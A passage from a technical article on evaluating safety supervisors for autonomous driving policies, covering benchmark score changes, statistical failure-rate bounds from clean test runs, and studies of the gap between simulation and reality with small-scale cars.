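They logged 96 route runs, and neither condition was ever met, so the gate never switched. But the average driving score of a version of LMDrive that received richer scene descriptions dropped from 40.45 to 35.74 when they added the supervisor. The drop was probably caused by the supervisor's software, which also limited steering to 0.8 and throttle to 0.9, on scales that run to 1, throughout every drive.

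Li and colleagues think that the richer descriptions led the policy to steer more sharply around hazards, and that the steering limit cut these manoeuvres short. Repeating the runs without the limits would test that explanation. The drop is also somewhat uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the two scores overlap slightly (36.7–44.2 and 34.4–37.1). Without the richer descriptions, adding the supervisor raised the score by 0.68, which is well within the margin of error.

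Without a log of activations, a reader would probably have blamed the drop on bad switching. A fair comparison therefore needs a third version, with the gate's software attached but switching disabled. Any difference between that version and the plain policy comes from something other than overrides.

Zero activations may mean that the policy never made the errors the supervisor checks for, or that the supervisor's conditions could not trigger. The first condition, as written, applies to a car that has received the command to turn but is still driving straight toward the junction. That should be common unless the command arrives very late, so zero activations are surprising. Testers can check whether the conditions work by deliberately feeding in a wrong turn and a blocked car. If the supervisor doesn't activate in those tests, its zero activations on the benchmark are not evidence that the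 policy avoided these errors.

The same study tested a gate that fired too often. It braked whenever the time to a predicted collision fell below two seconds, and it lowered LMDrive's score from 32.49 to 22.02. False alarms made the car stop and restart until some routes ran out of time.

### What a clean test can prove

If a car fails with probability f on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is

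(1 − f)ⁿ.

The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the f for which this chance is 5%. Solving for f gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a car completes all 220 Bench2Drive routes without a failure, its true failure rate could therefore still be about 1.4% per route.

The real bound is weaker if the routes are not independent. Bench2Drive has five routes for each scenario, and a gate that handles one of the five may well handle the other four. If each group of five were only as informative as a single route, there would be only 44 independent tests, and the bound would be nearly 7%. Running all 220 routes three times would reduce the bound to 3/660 only if repeating a route were as informative as running a new one.

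Short routes also add up to little driving. Fail2Drive's 200 routes average 219 metres and total about 44 kilometres. Showing that a car meets the earlier target of fewer than one accident in 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without an accident. A thousand simulators running at normal speed could complete those hours in under two weeks, but the result would apply only to the mixture of traffic, weather and hazards that they produced. Benchmark routes concentrate hazards on purpose, so their failure rates cannot be converted into failures per hour of ordinary driving.

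The harm done by false alarms needs its own test. In the earlier example, the fallback had to ruin fewer than about one in 3,300 drives that would have succeeded. Confirming that requires about 9,900 unnecessary overrides with no ruined drives. A benchmark with 220 routes is too small to provide that many, but a paired test can do so by forcing the fallback to take over at random moments of safe driving.

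### From simulated to real cars

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a one-sixteenth-scale car on a real indoor track with a simulated copy on a digital replica of the track. The researchers disturbed the camera images with noise, blur, artificial weather or patterns designed to mislead the network. They tested 321 combinations of network and disturbance once in each setting, and the outcome was equally severe in both for nearly 60% of them. With ordinary image faults, the real car did worse in 27% of cases and the simulated car in 15%. The misleading patterns never led to a worse outcome for the real car than for the simulated one.

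In 86 of the combinations, the simulated car completed its lap without leaving the track, but the real car left the track in 25 of those 86. The simulator may not be the cause of every mismatch. Each setting had its own networks, trained on images from that setting, and each combination ran only once, so ordinary variation between runs could account for some mismatches.

The networks were more uncertain on the real car than in simulation, so a gate with a threshold set in simulation would fire too often on the road. For example, if scores follow an exponential distribution in both settings and 1% of simulated frames exceed the threshold, nearly 5% of real frames will exceed it when real scores are 50% higher on average. The simulated scores were still useful for ranking. The more uncertain half of the clean laps included 21 of the 25 that failed on the real car, so testers with limited track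 time could start with those laps.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) added two steps between simulation and reality, again with a small car. In one, a real car moved while its software received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the car used its real sensors and a computer inserted virtual objects into the sensor data. The table gives the number of failed runs.

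| System and course | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar-based system, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator produced failures that did not happen in reality and missed others that did. The evidence is stronger for the failures that occurred only in simulation. If the simulated and real failure rates were equal, their split of five to none would arise less than 1% of the time, while the split for the missed failures, four in eight to none in eight, would arise about 8% of the time. The camera network had trained only on real images, which probably explains why it failed with simulated ones.

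Perception caused the lidar-based system's missed failures. When the researchers gave it the obstacles' exact positions, it had no failures in either setting. A gate that reads exact positions from a simulator would have the same unfair advantage. The simulated car also turned left about 45% more tightly than the real one, so a fallback that steers around obstacles could succeed in simulation with a turn that the real car can't make.

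Engineers at several companies describe similar limits in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study. Shadows, reflections and sensor effects remain hard to reproduce, and a simulation good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. A rule check on the planned path should therefore transfer better from simulation to the road than a gate that depends on camera images, provided the check receives accurate information about the scene.

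More realistic images alone are not enough to show whether a test result will hold on the road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that only 61 reported measurements from more than one area, such as both sensor data and driving behaviour. Even those measurements do not show which differences change a test's result.

Engineers can measure part of the gap between simulation and reality for a particular gate without risk by running it silently in a real car that a person is driving. If the gate raises ten alarms an hour there and two an hour in simulated traffic of the same kind, its threshold needs recalibrating. Silent running produces few real failures, so it provides little evidence of how often the gate misses them. Mixed-reality tests on a closed track are promising for measuring misses because they combine a real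 car, brakes and sensors with a simulated pedestrian or oncoming vehicle.
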